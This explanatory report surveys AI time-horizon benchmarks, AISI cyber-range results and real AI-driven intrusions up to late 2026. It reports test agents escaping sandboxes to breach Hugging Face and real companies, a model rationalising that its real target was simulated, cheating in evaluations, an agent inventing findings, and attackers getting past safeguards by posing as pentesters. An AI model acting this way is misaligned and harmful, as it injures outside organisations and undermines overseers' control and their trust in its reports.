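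METR's measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The six models' horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. Apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise, while GPT-5.5 sped up the training by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many weren't very original.

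At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work. That is a respectable figure, and stronger models have come out since. But the agents still fell behind people as the budget grew, even though the contest is scored by time, which gave them the kind of feedback that should suit them. The easy improvements were gone by then, and the human contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

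An intrusion involves both kinds of work, so progress on METR's main series carries over much more directly to some stages of an attack than to others. For instance, deciding which of a hundred machines is worth the risk of touching is much like a researcher deciding what to try next.

### Does the gap widen?

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the benchmark has misled people about both how capable agents are and how fast they improve. He starts from the data that AI companies have published about their own work. OpenAI published monthly success rates by task length in September and extended them in November. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period when it launched its Gemini Argon model.

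Naam finds that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible assignments and for faults in the agents' tools. Forecasters' benchmark-based estimates are about six hours for Google's models and about nine hours for OpenAI's, which are 41 and 33 times longer.

Naam accepts that METR's use of newcomers explains a factor of up to ten. Naam attributes the rest to the messiness of real work, because benchmarks tend to leave out the vague and tangled tasks that fill a working day.

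A constant gap would matter little in the long run. Even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, which would take agents about two years at 3.6 months each. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict, and more slowly still than in *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 forecast of rapid AI progress. If that continues, projections from the benchmark will become less accurate every month.

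There are good reasons to doubt the size of Naam's numbers. Forecasters estimated most of the long benchmark horizons by taking a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, and assuming that every five points double the 80% horizon. The longest directly measured figure that Naam cites is four hours at 80%, for the early Claude Mythos Preview on METR's own chart. Part of the 33-fold gap may therefore be an error in the conversion. The period from June to October is also short, and OpenAI's researchers may have changed what they delegated during it.

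Measuring at 80% success instead of 50% makes the largest difference. The rough curves fitted to OpenAI's two groups of tasks showed the 50% horizon doubling every five months, but they put the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. On that measure agents hardly improved in seven months. The estimate is far below the two-hour tasks used to fit the curves, so it deserves little weight alone, but it agrees well with Naam's figure. Apparently agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. METR found a similar pattern with Claude Opus 4.5, which set a record at 50% but not at 80%.

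Naam is therefore right that real work trails the benchmark, and probably right that the gap is widening. Even at a 50% success rate, if task length doubles every five months in real work and every 3.6 months on the benchmark, the gap would nearly double each year, though that is much slower than the comparison at 80% suggests. Attackers who can tolerate failed attempts benefit at the faster pace, and the others have gained much less.

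Revenue growth points the other way from Naam's data, though it is less direct evidence. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. Customers would be unlikely to pay so much more for agents that had stopped improving at real work. But revenue also rises when more people sign up, and the overall growth rate rose partly because Anthropic, which was growing faster than OpenAI, became a bigger share of the total.

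The typical OpenAI researcher's agents were active for the equivalent of half an eight-hour working day per calendar day in May and 5.7 working days in October. More than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of computing a day. These figures show heavy use, and perhaps high value, but they count failed runs the same as successful ones.

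People's own impressions of the benefit are a poor guide. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI, yet believed it had sped them up. METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools but could not get reliable results, partly because many developers now refuse to work without AI and so would not join the comparison group. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a survey instead. Participants' median estimates were that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 and their speed by 3. They put the multiplier for value at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 a year later. METR doubts that the effects are that large. The answers agree with Naam's view in one respect, because METR's time horizons grew about tenfold in the same year, while people who used the tools reported a far smaller change in what they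 got done.

### Signs of a change of pace at Anthropic

If AI helps to build better AI, the doubling time could shorten again. METR looked for this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its researchers saw staff surveys, the scores of unreleased models, and internal data on training and computing power, and they conducted about 15 interviews. The newsletter writer Zvi quotes the findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

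METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing also on evidence it could not publish, METR estimates that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

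The researchers are confident that a faster increase in training compute did not cause the speed-up. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI. Staff said the AI mainly assists while people still direct the research, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In informal polls, employees put their own gain from the newest model at up to 12 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because a faster employee does not make a whole company faster by the same factor.

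Outsiders can check very little of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. METR admits that it has to ask the public to rely on its judgment more than it would like. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also mentions disagreements within METR's team. Critics quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) question how well METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation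 it needs.

Other explanations also fit the published scores. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart several ways and found that a one-time jump with the first Mythos model, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits well. Naam adds that Anthropic spent part of the period catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR notes that the index favours tasks that are easy to verify and that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow, either of which would exaggerate the speed-up. The estimated speed-up could also be too low if AI is doing a growing share of the research.

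Forecasters use a rule of five index points per doubling of the 80% horizon. dprkay reads the recent slope of METR's chart as 29 points a year. If Anthropic's index has the same scale as Epoch's, the horizon is doubling about every two months, compared with about every four at the earlier pace. But according to the iXBT article, OpenAI put the progress of leading models since August 2025 at 16.4 points a year, or one doubling every 3.7 months. The same rule also produced benchmark horizons dozens of times longer than those in Naam's data, so it is a better guide to future test scores than to future work.

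The models behind the steepest part of Anthropic's curve had also not yet been released. Attackers mostly have to use public models. Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time for those models at 3.6 months, close to the pace of 2024 and 2025. A speed-up inside the companies would reach public models only when the companies release their newer models.

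## How much of an attack can models carry out alone in tests?

METR's time horizons are mostly for software work, so they are only a rough guide to hacking. The UK's AISI tests hacking directly, using short tasks that each test one skill and cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In a range, a model must chain dozens of steps across several machines, as AISI says real attacks require. By late 2026, two models could take control of a well-protected range in every attempt they completed, though they started inside the network and no security team was defending it. In the same year, test agents also accidentally broke into real organisations, which showed how some real defences compare with simulated ones.

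### Short tasks

The full suite has 96 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a web application or working out what an unfamiliar program does. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts 70 of them into four levels of difficulty. Eighteen suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit people with one to three years in the field, 19 suit people with three to ten years, and eight need an expert with more than ten years.

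AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest, much as METR does. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* focuses on the 80% time horizon, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Without that cap, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The cap makes every model look weaker than it is, especially new models, because they gain the most from extra tokens. Measured growth is therefore probably slower than actual growth. In summer 2026 AISI reported that raising the cap changes how fast the leading models appear to improve.

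In November 2025 AISI estimated that the hacking time horizon was doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The first rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 in a year and the second by almost 6. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's 80% horizons over a similar period. This gives the February estimate some support, but METR's suite includes some cybersecurity tasks, so the two results are not fully independent.

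Two models then beat the trend by a wide margin. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, even with the cap. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. If horizons had kept doubling every 4.7 months, Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon in autumn 2025 would have grown to only about 45 minutes by April 2026. Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest model at hacking then, but even a one-hour horizon would have grown to less than three hours.

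AISI did not know whether the two results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and its tasks were too short to show which. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and AISI has few human timings for the six longest. The suite could no longer measure the best models well, and neither could METR's. Cheating, which complicated METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, is also a problem for AISI, which reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

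### Attacks on a simulated network

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a small company with about 20 machines on four connected networks. The model starts with a foothold and must steal data from a protected internal database. This requires exploring the network, exploiting weaknesses, collecting passwords and moving from machine to machine. The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

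In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reported an average of 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. A newer version of the same model soon finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a second range that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

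Because errors compound over a long attack, a modest gain in reliability at each step can double the success rate. If all 32 steps were equally hard and models never repaired a mistake, a model that finished 30% of attempts would fail about one step in 27, and one that finished 60% would fail about one in 63. Ten attempts are too few to measure success rates well, though, since a model that succeeds 3 times could have a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

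By summer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were close to completing the whole range on average, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The strongest open-weight model that AISI had tested, GLM-5.2, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier. It matched the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or loses track of a long attack.

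On the ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the cap on the short tasks, and found that models would probably do better with even more. A full 100-million-token attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, or a little over $4 for each hour an expert would need. GLM-5.2 cost an estimated $46. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, cost $1.19 but got less far than Sonnet 4.5. At these prices, an attacker who can retry the same target can afford many failed attempts.

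A complete attack is always possible on the two ranges. According to AISI, they have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alert, so a clumsy step only uses up tokens. The builders also put the weaknesses there for the model to find. Because the attack begins after the first break-in, the ranges do not test whether a model can get into a network from outside.

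RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders for this reason. RAND's researchers also saw one model save time and money by using progress that a different model had made earlier on the same target, which most tests are not designed to measure. An organisation that only partly cleans up after an intrusion may therefore be easier to attack than the benchmarks suggest.

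### A network with defences

After April, AISI built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It has stronger security than "The Last Ones", and its builders planted no route for the model to find. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

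Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a cyber range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate systems for its offices, administrators and researchers. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, and the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic. Endpoint protection, software that watches each machine and blocks suspicious activity, was running. AISI told the models to take control of the research division's Windows systems and gave them no hints.

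| Model | Successes in completed attempts | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had come close to finishing "The Last Ones" but failed every attempt here. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, needed little more than a third of the time and money. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. With 12 successes in 12 attempts, the true success rate could still be as low as about 75%.

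The models formed hypotheses about how the systems worked, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in any of its earlier ranges. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer.

How far the result applies to real networks depends partly on where the models started. AISI meant them to begin outside the network, but a setup error let them reach internal systems directly, though still without passwords. AISI called this "a position of assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, 2026, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). AISI plans to test starts from outside and inside separately. Until then, Zero Energy gives no direct evidence of whether models can break into a network from outside.

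Endpoint protection ran automatically, but no security team, human or AI, investigated alerts or cut off compromised machines. According to Help Net Security, AISI had also switched off one group of Windows protections because it didn't work well with the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The models had to gain control but did not need to find valuable data or stay hidden. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that limit hacking in the models' public versions.

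In other ways, the range was harder to attack than many real targets, as it had no employees to trick and no forgotten old machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh thinks it may be more secure than many live company networks. Haigh warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But Haigh also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own.

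Irregular, which worked with AISI on token budgets, tested GPT-6 Astra on real products instead of a simulated network. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges on current software and hardware, none with planted flaws. The model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system and one in a common browser. To use the browser flaw in a real attack, an attacker would also have to break a layer of protection that Irregular had turned off.

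Neither model solved any of the challenges Irregular rated hardest, and the company concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The same model took over Zero Energy every time. The most likely explanation is that a network has many machines and accounts, so an attacker needs just one weak combination among them, whereas a single well-built product offers far fewer ways in. Irregular's difficulty ratings are rough, however. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard but only 30% of those rated medium.

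### Test agents in real systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that during an internal test, its models had caused a security incident at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports that the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, were looking for the solution to a test problem. They escaped from an isolated environment by exploiting a zero-day vulnerability.

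OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of the servers that run Hugging Face's live service. They gained full control of at least one, obtained passwords or keys for live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also broke into OpenAI's own internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring.

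Hugging Face's security team and its own AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion, but by then the attacking agents had reached dozens of servers. OpenAI's security team separately noticed the unusual activity.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which ran the test environment.

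Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. In four runs it obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 real systems installed within about an hour. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to reach more of that company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the company as real.

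In the Mythos 5 case, the model needed an account that it could not open, so it tried several workarounds, backtracked and eventually found one that worked. Early in its reasoning, it recognised that publishing the software would be wrong on the real internet, but it then convinced itself that everything around it was simulated. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that its target was real and carried on anyway. Anthropic cautions against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases.

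Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company's first search, which relied on AI agents, had missed the relevant runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a separate incident in which AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. AISI describes these actions as sustained and directed at real people and organisations.

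Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at Mitiga, reports that Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached an outside system in May. According to the executive, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by test agents between July and October, and about half affected outsiders. The executive's own tally of company reports and other documented cases puts the number at probably over 80. Both figures include actions other than break-ins, and Mitiga sells security services.

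Some of these real targets were easier than Zero Energy in one respect. Anthropic says that Claude used only basic techniques against the three organisations and found no complex flaws. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed anything. *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written by McKerchar for the security company Sophos, argues that basic security still decides the outcome. Hugging Face stopped a more sophisticated intrusion while these organisations missed a simple one, which supports this argument.

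The incidents are not a fair sample of real networks, though. They came to light because the agents got in, and nobody has published how often test agents tried a real target and failed. The one success among 9,000 scanned targets does not give a success rate, because the model stopped when it identified its victim as real.

### Quick and slow feedback

In the earlier evidence on software work, models did best where a computer could check the result quickly. Some parts of an attack can be checked this way, but others can't. The table below is an inference from what an agent can observe at each stage, not a published finding.

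| Stage | What the agent learns quickly | What it learns late or never |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and studying a target | Whether a server responds | Whether the target is worth the effort |
| Getting in | Whether an exploit worked | Whether the reader of a message has become suspicious |
| Moving through the network | Whether a password works on another machine | Whether that login looked odd to a defender |
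| Keeping access | Whether the connection still works | Whether defenders have found it and are watching |
| Taking data or money | Whether the files arrived | Whether they are the ones that matter |

AISI's ranges mostly test the kind of work in the middle column. Irregular's results give some idea of the other kind. On its small, self-contained challenges, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at attacking networks and at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At evasion (avoiding detection), it scored 52%, against 51% for the older model. Irregular does not explain why evasion improved less. Slow feedback is a plausible cause, because a model can't easily learn from an alarm it never detects. But the whole set has only 22 challenges, so a few unusually hard ones could also have kept the evasion score flat.

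The type of defence matters too. When endpoint protection blocks an action, the agent can see that it failed and try something else. This may be one reason the automatic defences in Zero Energy did not stop the Astra models. A security team that quietly watches an intruder before acting gives the agent no such signal.

An attacker can speed up some of the slow feedback by rehearsing. Anyone can install common security software on a private machine and see what it catches. It is much harder to rehearse against a particular company's staff, who know which logins are normal on their network.

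## How much of real attacks do AI agents already run?

By late 2026, AI agents were carrying out most of the steps in some real intrusions, while people chose the targets and approved the key decisions. At least one operation let its agents find and exploit flaws without human approval. But in the well-documented cases, criminals and spies never left agents to work unattended from the first look at a target to the theft of its data. The closest case was an accident in July, when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face.

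### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations in several countries. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the attackers got into a handful of them.

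The group had built its own scaffold, which connected Claude to ordinary, mostly open-source security-testing tools and kept track of each attack over several days. The scaffold split the work into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on their own, and passed them to separate copies of Claude. The operators also told Claude that they worked for real cybersecurity firms and were testing defences, and the deception worked long enough for them to launch the campaign.

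A person started each attack by naming a target. Claude then studied the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote an exploit and checked that it would work. It wrote up its findings, and a person decided whether to go ahead. Once inside, Claude collected passwords and worked out which systems they opened, but a person had to approve using them to move deeper into the network. Claude also sorted the data it found by intelligence value, and a person made the final decision on what to take. This is step 3 on the four-step scale. An attacker Anthropic identified in June 2025 also used Claude during intrusions but directed the work throughout, which is step 2.

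Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people supplied 10 to 20% of the total effort. It inferred this from the pattern and pace of the requests, which at times came several per second, far faster than a person could type. The percentages depend on how work is measured, which Anthropic does not specify. In one of the report's two examples with working times, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a flaw and getting in, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours searching and copying a database, while a person spent 5 to 20 minutes. Measured by time, people did between 1% and 14% of the work in these examples. Anthropic's higher overall figure for people may also include choosing targets and setting up the attacks.

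Those few minutes mattered because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have passwords that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The approvals gave a person a chance to catch such errors, and they also divided a long intrusion into stretches of a few hours.

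Outside researchers objected that they could check little in the report. It does not name the victims, show how Anthropic calculated the 80 to 90%, or include technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other companies could look for in their own records. Anthropic says it notified the affected organisations and shared information with the authorities and industry partners, so some outsiders may know more. It also acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude. Its records would miss anything the operators did by hand or with another company's model, so the human share could be larger than the estimate.

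Still, the order of events is believable, because Anthropic had little to gain from revealing that a simple cover story had got past its safeguards or that its model invented results. The description of who approved what supports the division of labour well, but not the exact percentage.

### A theft built and run in six hours

Most of the attackers in Anthropic's records were less ambitious. Attackers used AI to prepare attacks in 67% of the 832 cases that Guru and colleagues studied, according to Inc.'s *AI Is Changing How Cyber Attacks Happen* (2026). Preparation includes tasks such as writing malware, which a person can give to AI one at a time.

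Google's threat analysts see a different part of the problem, partly because the Google subsidiary Mandiant investigates break-ins for clients. Their report of 8 September 2026 describes a case from the second quarter of the year, which Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) summarises. An attacker who was probably after money broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions for agents to run a campaign to steal passwords and keys from other organisations. Planning, building and running the campaign took less than six hours and yielded thousands of credentials.

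The agents scanned for weak systems, fixed errors and kept changing their internet addresses. Because they worked from the first victim's cloud account, their traffic seemed to come from a legitimate business. CyberInsider reports that Google considered the techniques familiar but the speed and independence of the operation new.

This was step 3, but for only part of an intrusion. The agents gathered credentials from many places, which is one fairly short task repeated thousands of times. Google does not describe them using those credentials to move through any single company's network, or say how the attacker first got into the cloud account. The six hours is how long the whole operation ran, not a time horizon.

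Google found signs of similar projects elsewhere. One exposed server held a system for sorting and testing more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys to cloud and AI services. A Chinese espionage group used Google's Gemini model to design a framework that would observe a target, reason about it and choose the next action. Google shut down the group's accounts while it was still trying to build the framework. Another Chinese group was experimenting with several companies' models to automate break-ins and the steps that follow.

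In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, says that all attackers probably use AI in some way by now. But Google said in the same September report that it had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous pipeline against real targets.

### exploit_agent

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published ten weeks later on 16 November, describes a multi-agent system called exploit_agent, which Google's analysts found on a server its operator had left open to the internet.

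The system watched for updates to popular web applications. When one appeared, it compared the code before and after the change, worked out which flaw the update fixed, then wrote and launched an exploit. It was therefore attacking n-days, flaws that already had a fix. It ran on several language models, some hosted on the operator's own machines. On the server, Google found an analysis of access controls in Spectra, a WordPress add-on. Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* notes that this shows the system examined that code but does not prove it broke into sites using the add-on.

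Google's claim is narrower than many of the headlines. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* quotes Google's claim that attackers had managed to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop". That covers finding a flaw and using it to get in, but not spreading through a network, hiding there or choosing which data to steal.

Yet TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reported this as a complete attack. Journal de l'Économie's *Un seuil important a été dépassé* wrote that hackers had given AI the entire attack chain, but the chain it described ends when the exploit runs, which is only the second of an intrusion's five stages. Google encouraged the confusion with its short announcement, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, which goes on to promote a Google security product.

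Google's forecasts show that its analysts did not think exploit_agent, or anything else they had seen, was a complete autonomous attack. They put the current threat at the fifth of seven stages on their own scale, according to Journal de l'Économie, and expected simple attacks to run with almost no human involvement within one to three months. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that they expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months.

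The server also held data stolen from victims, along with scripts for exploring internal networks, guessing passwords and keeping control of hacked websites, which shows that the operator did more than experiment. But NDTV notes that Google doesn't explicitly link the stolen data to an exploit the system wrote or say how many victims there were. Google also doesn't say whether agents or a person ran these scripts. A comment in the settings file described the system as a pilot. The comments were in Russian, which is weak evidence of where the operator came from, and Google did not name a group or a state.

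So exploit_agent reached step 4 only for breaking in, where one would also expect unattended agents to appear first. According to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*, Google thinks language models do well with patched flaws because the material is limited to a few sources, such as the code before and after the patch and the notes published with the update. Agents also get quick feedback when breaking in, and a failure on one website does the operator very little harm.

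Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a case that shows the same limit more clearly. A Chinese-speaking attacker ran an agent on a DeepSeek model and sent it orders through Telegram. The agent picked out targets and their weaknesses, found exploit tools and started attacks without human intervention. But the damage Unit 42 could confirm came from attacks the attacker carried out by hand.

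Attackers can also move fast without an unattended agent. In late August 2026, an attacker exploited two linked flaws in PaperCut, print-management software used by many companies and schools. The security firm GreyNoise thinks the attacker probably used AI to write and test the exploits. According to Clubic's *Google a repéré des pirates*, the attack began four days after the flaws became public and compromised 440 servers in 48 countries. The attacker gained control of the whole network at 12 victims, in one case within five minutes of getting in. The attack did more confirmed damage than anything Google has tied to exploit_agent, and it was step 2 work if GreyNoise is right about how AI was involved.

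### Ready-made attack frameworks

The groups behind the 2025 espionage campaign and exploit_agent had to assemble their own scaffolds. By autumn 2026, other attackers could download one. Programmers had built agentic frameworks to automate penetration testing, in which companies hire people to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. Attackers used the same frameworks without permission from their targets.

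The most widely abused tool is ARTEX, which a developer using the name Autumn-27 published in July 2026. The user states a goal in plain language, and a group of agents plan and carry out the attack, adjusting to what they find. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the user connects one. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using it since at least August. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* lists finance, government, defence, energy and healthcare among the targeted sectors. In some intrusions, attackers went from first targeting a victim to gaining administrator-level access in under three hours.

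The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, saying it was meant only for authorised tests, but copies and a paid version kept circulating. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet, according to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*. Some may belong to legitimate testers, and the total number of installations is probably much higher because careful users would not leave their panels exposed.

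Other frameworks appear in fewer documented attacks. CAIRN's agents repeatedly observe their surroundings, interpret what they find, decide and act. Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026) reports that Google saw attackers use CAIRN in intrusions against organisations including American aerospace companies. Google also saw someone use a modified version of PentAGI to study and scan organisations across Asia from late August to early October. Scanning is only the first stage of an attack, and Google reported no break-ins from that campaign. Attackers also used CyberStrikeAI against schools and colleges in Africa and Latin America. OKdiario's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado* reports that the security company Kaspersky found these attackers established themselves in two minutes but needed three to four days to take over the network. This fits test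 results, in which models are quickest at steps that give immediate feedback.

Republic World's *China-Aligned Hackers Used AI Tool To Target Over 2,250 Cloud Environments Worldwide* reports second-hand that investigators in Japan found ARTEX on six foreign servers aimed at about 80 businesses. India has warned of AI-driven attacks on financial and cryptocurrency businesses. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* gives figures for four larger campaigns.

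| Attacker using ARTEX | Targets | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-0940, a China-aligned group | More than 2,250 customer environments, reached through the software company ConnectWise | At least 162 compromised |
| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | More than 200 organisations in 14 countries | At least nine compromised |
| A Chinese-speaking attacker who also used Claude Code | Three South Korean banks | Personal data of about 67,000 people exposed |
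| A South Korean gang (seven arrests) | More than 90 organisations | About 8.2 million records stolen |

Reports disagree on how many targets Vapor Panda breached. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* also cites the security company CrowdStrike, but puts the number at about 140 in 11 days. The two figures may be based on different definitions of a breach. Depending on which is right, the group got into fewer than one target in 20 or well over half of them, so the case doesn't show how well ARTEX works.

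The FBI says ARTEX lets people with little technical skill run complex attacks. That is plausible, but the best-known cases are weak evidence for it. Storm-0940 has been active since 2021, and Vapor Panda is an established espionage group. ARTEX let both groups attack many more organisations at once. The South Korean gang might be a better example, but the published details don't cover its members' skill level.

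Although ARTEX works with the leading American models, the FBI found that attackers mostly connected Chinese ones, above all DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash family. The FBI saw no sign that these models refused requests presented as penetration testing. They were also capable enough, because the frameworks mainly exploit simple flaws in neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services. The growth of the longest time horizons therefore explains little of the autumn's wave of attacks directly, since cheaper models in a good scaffold were enough.

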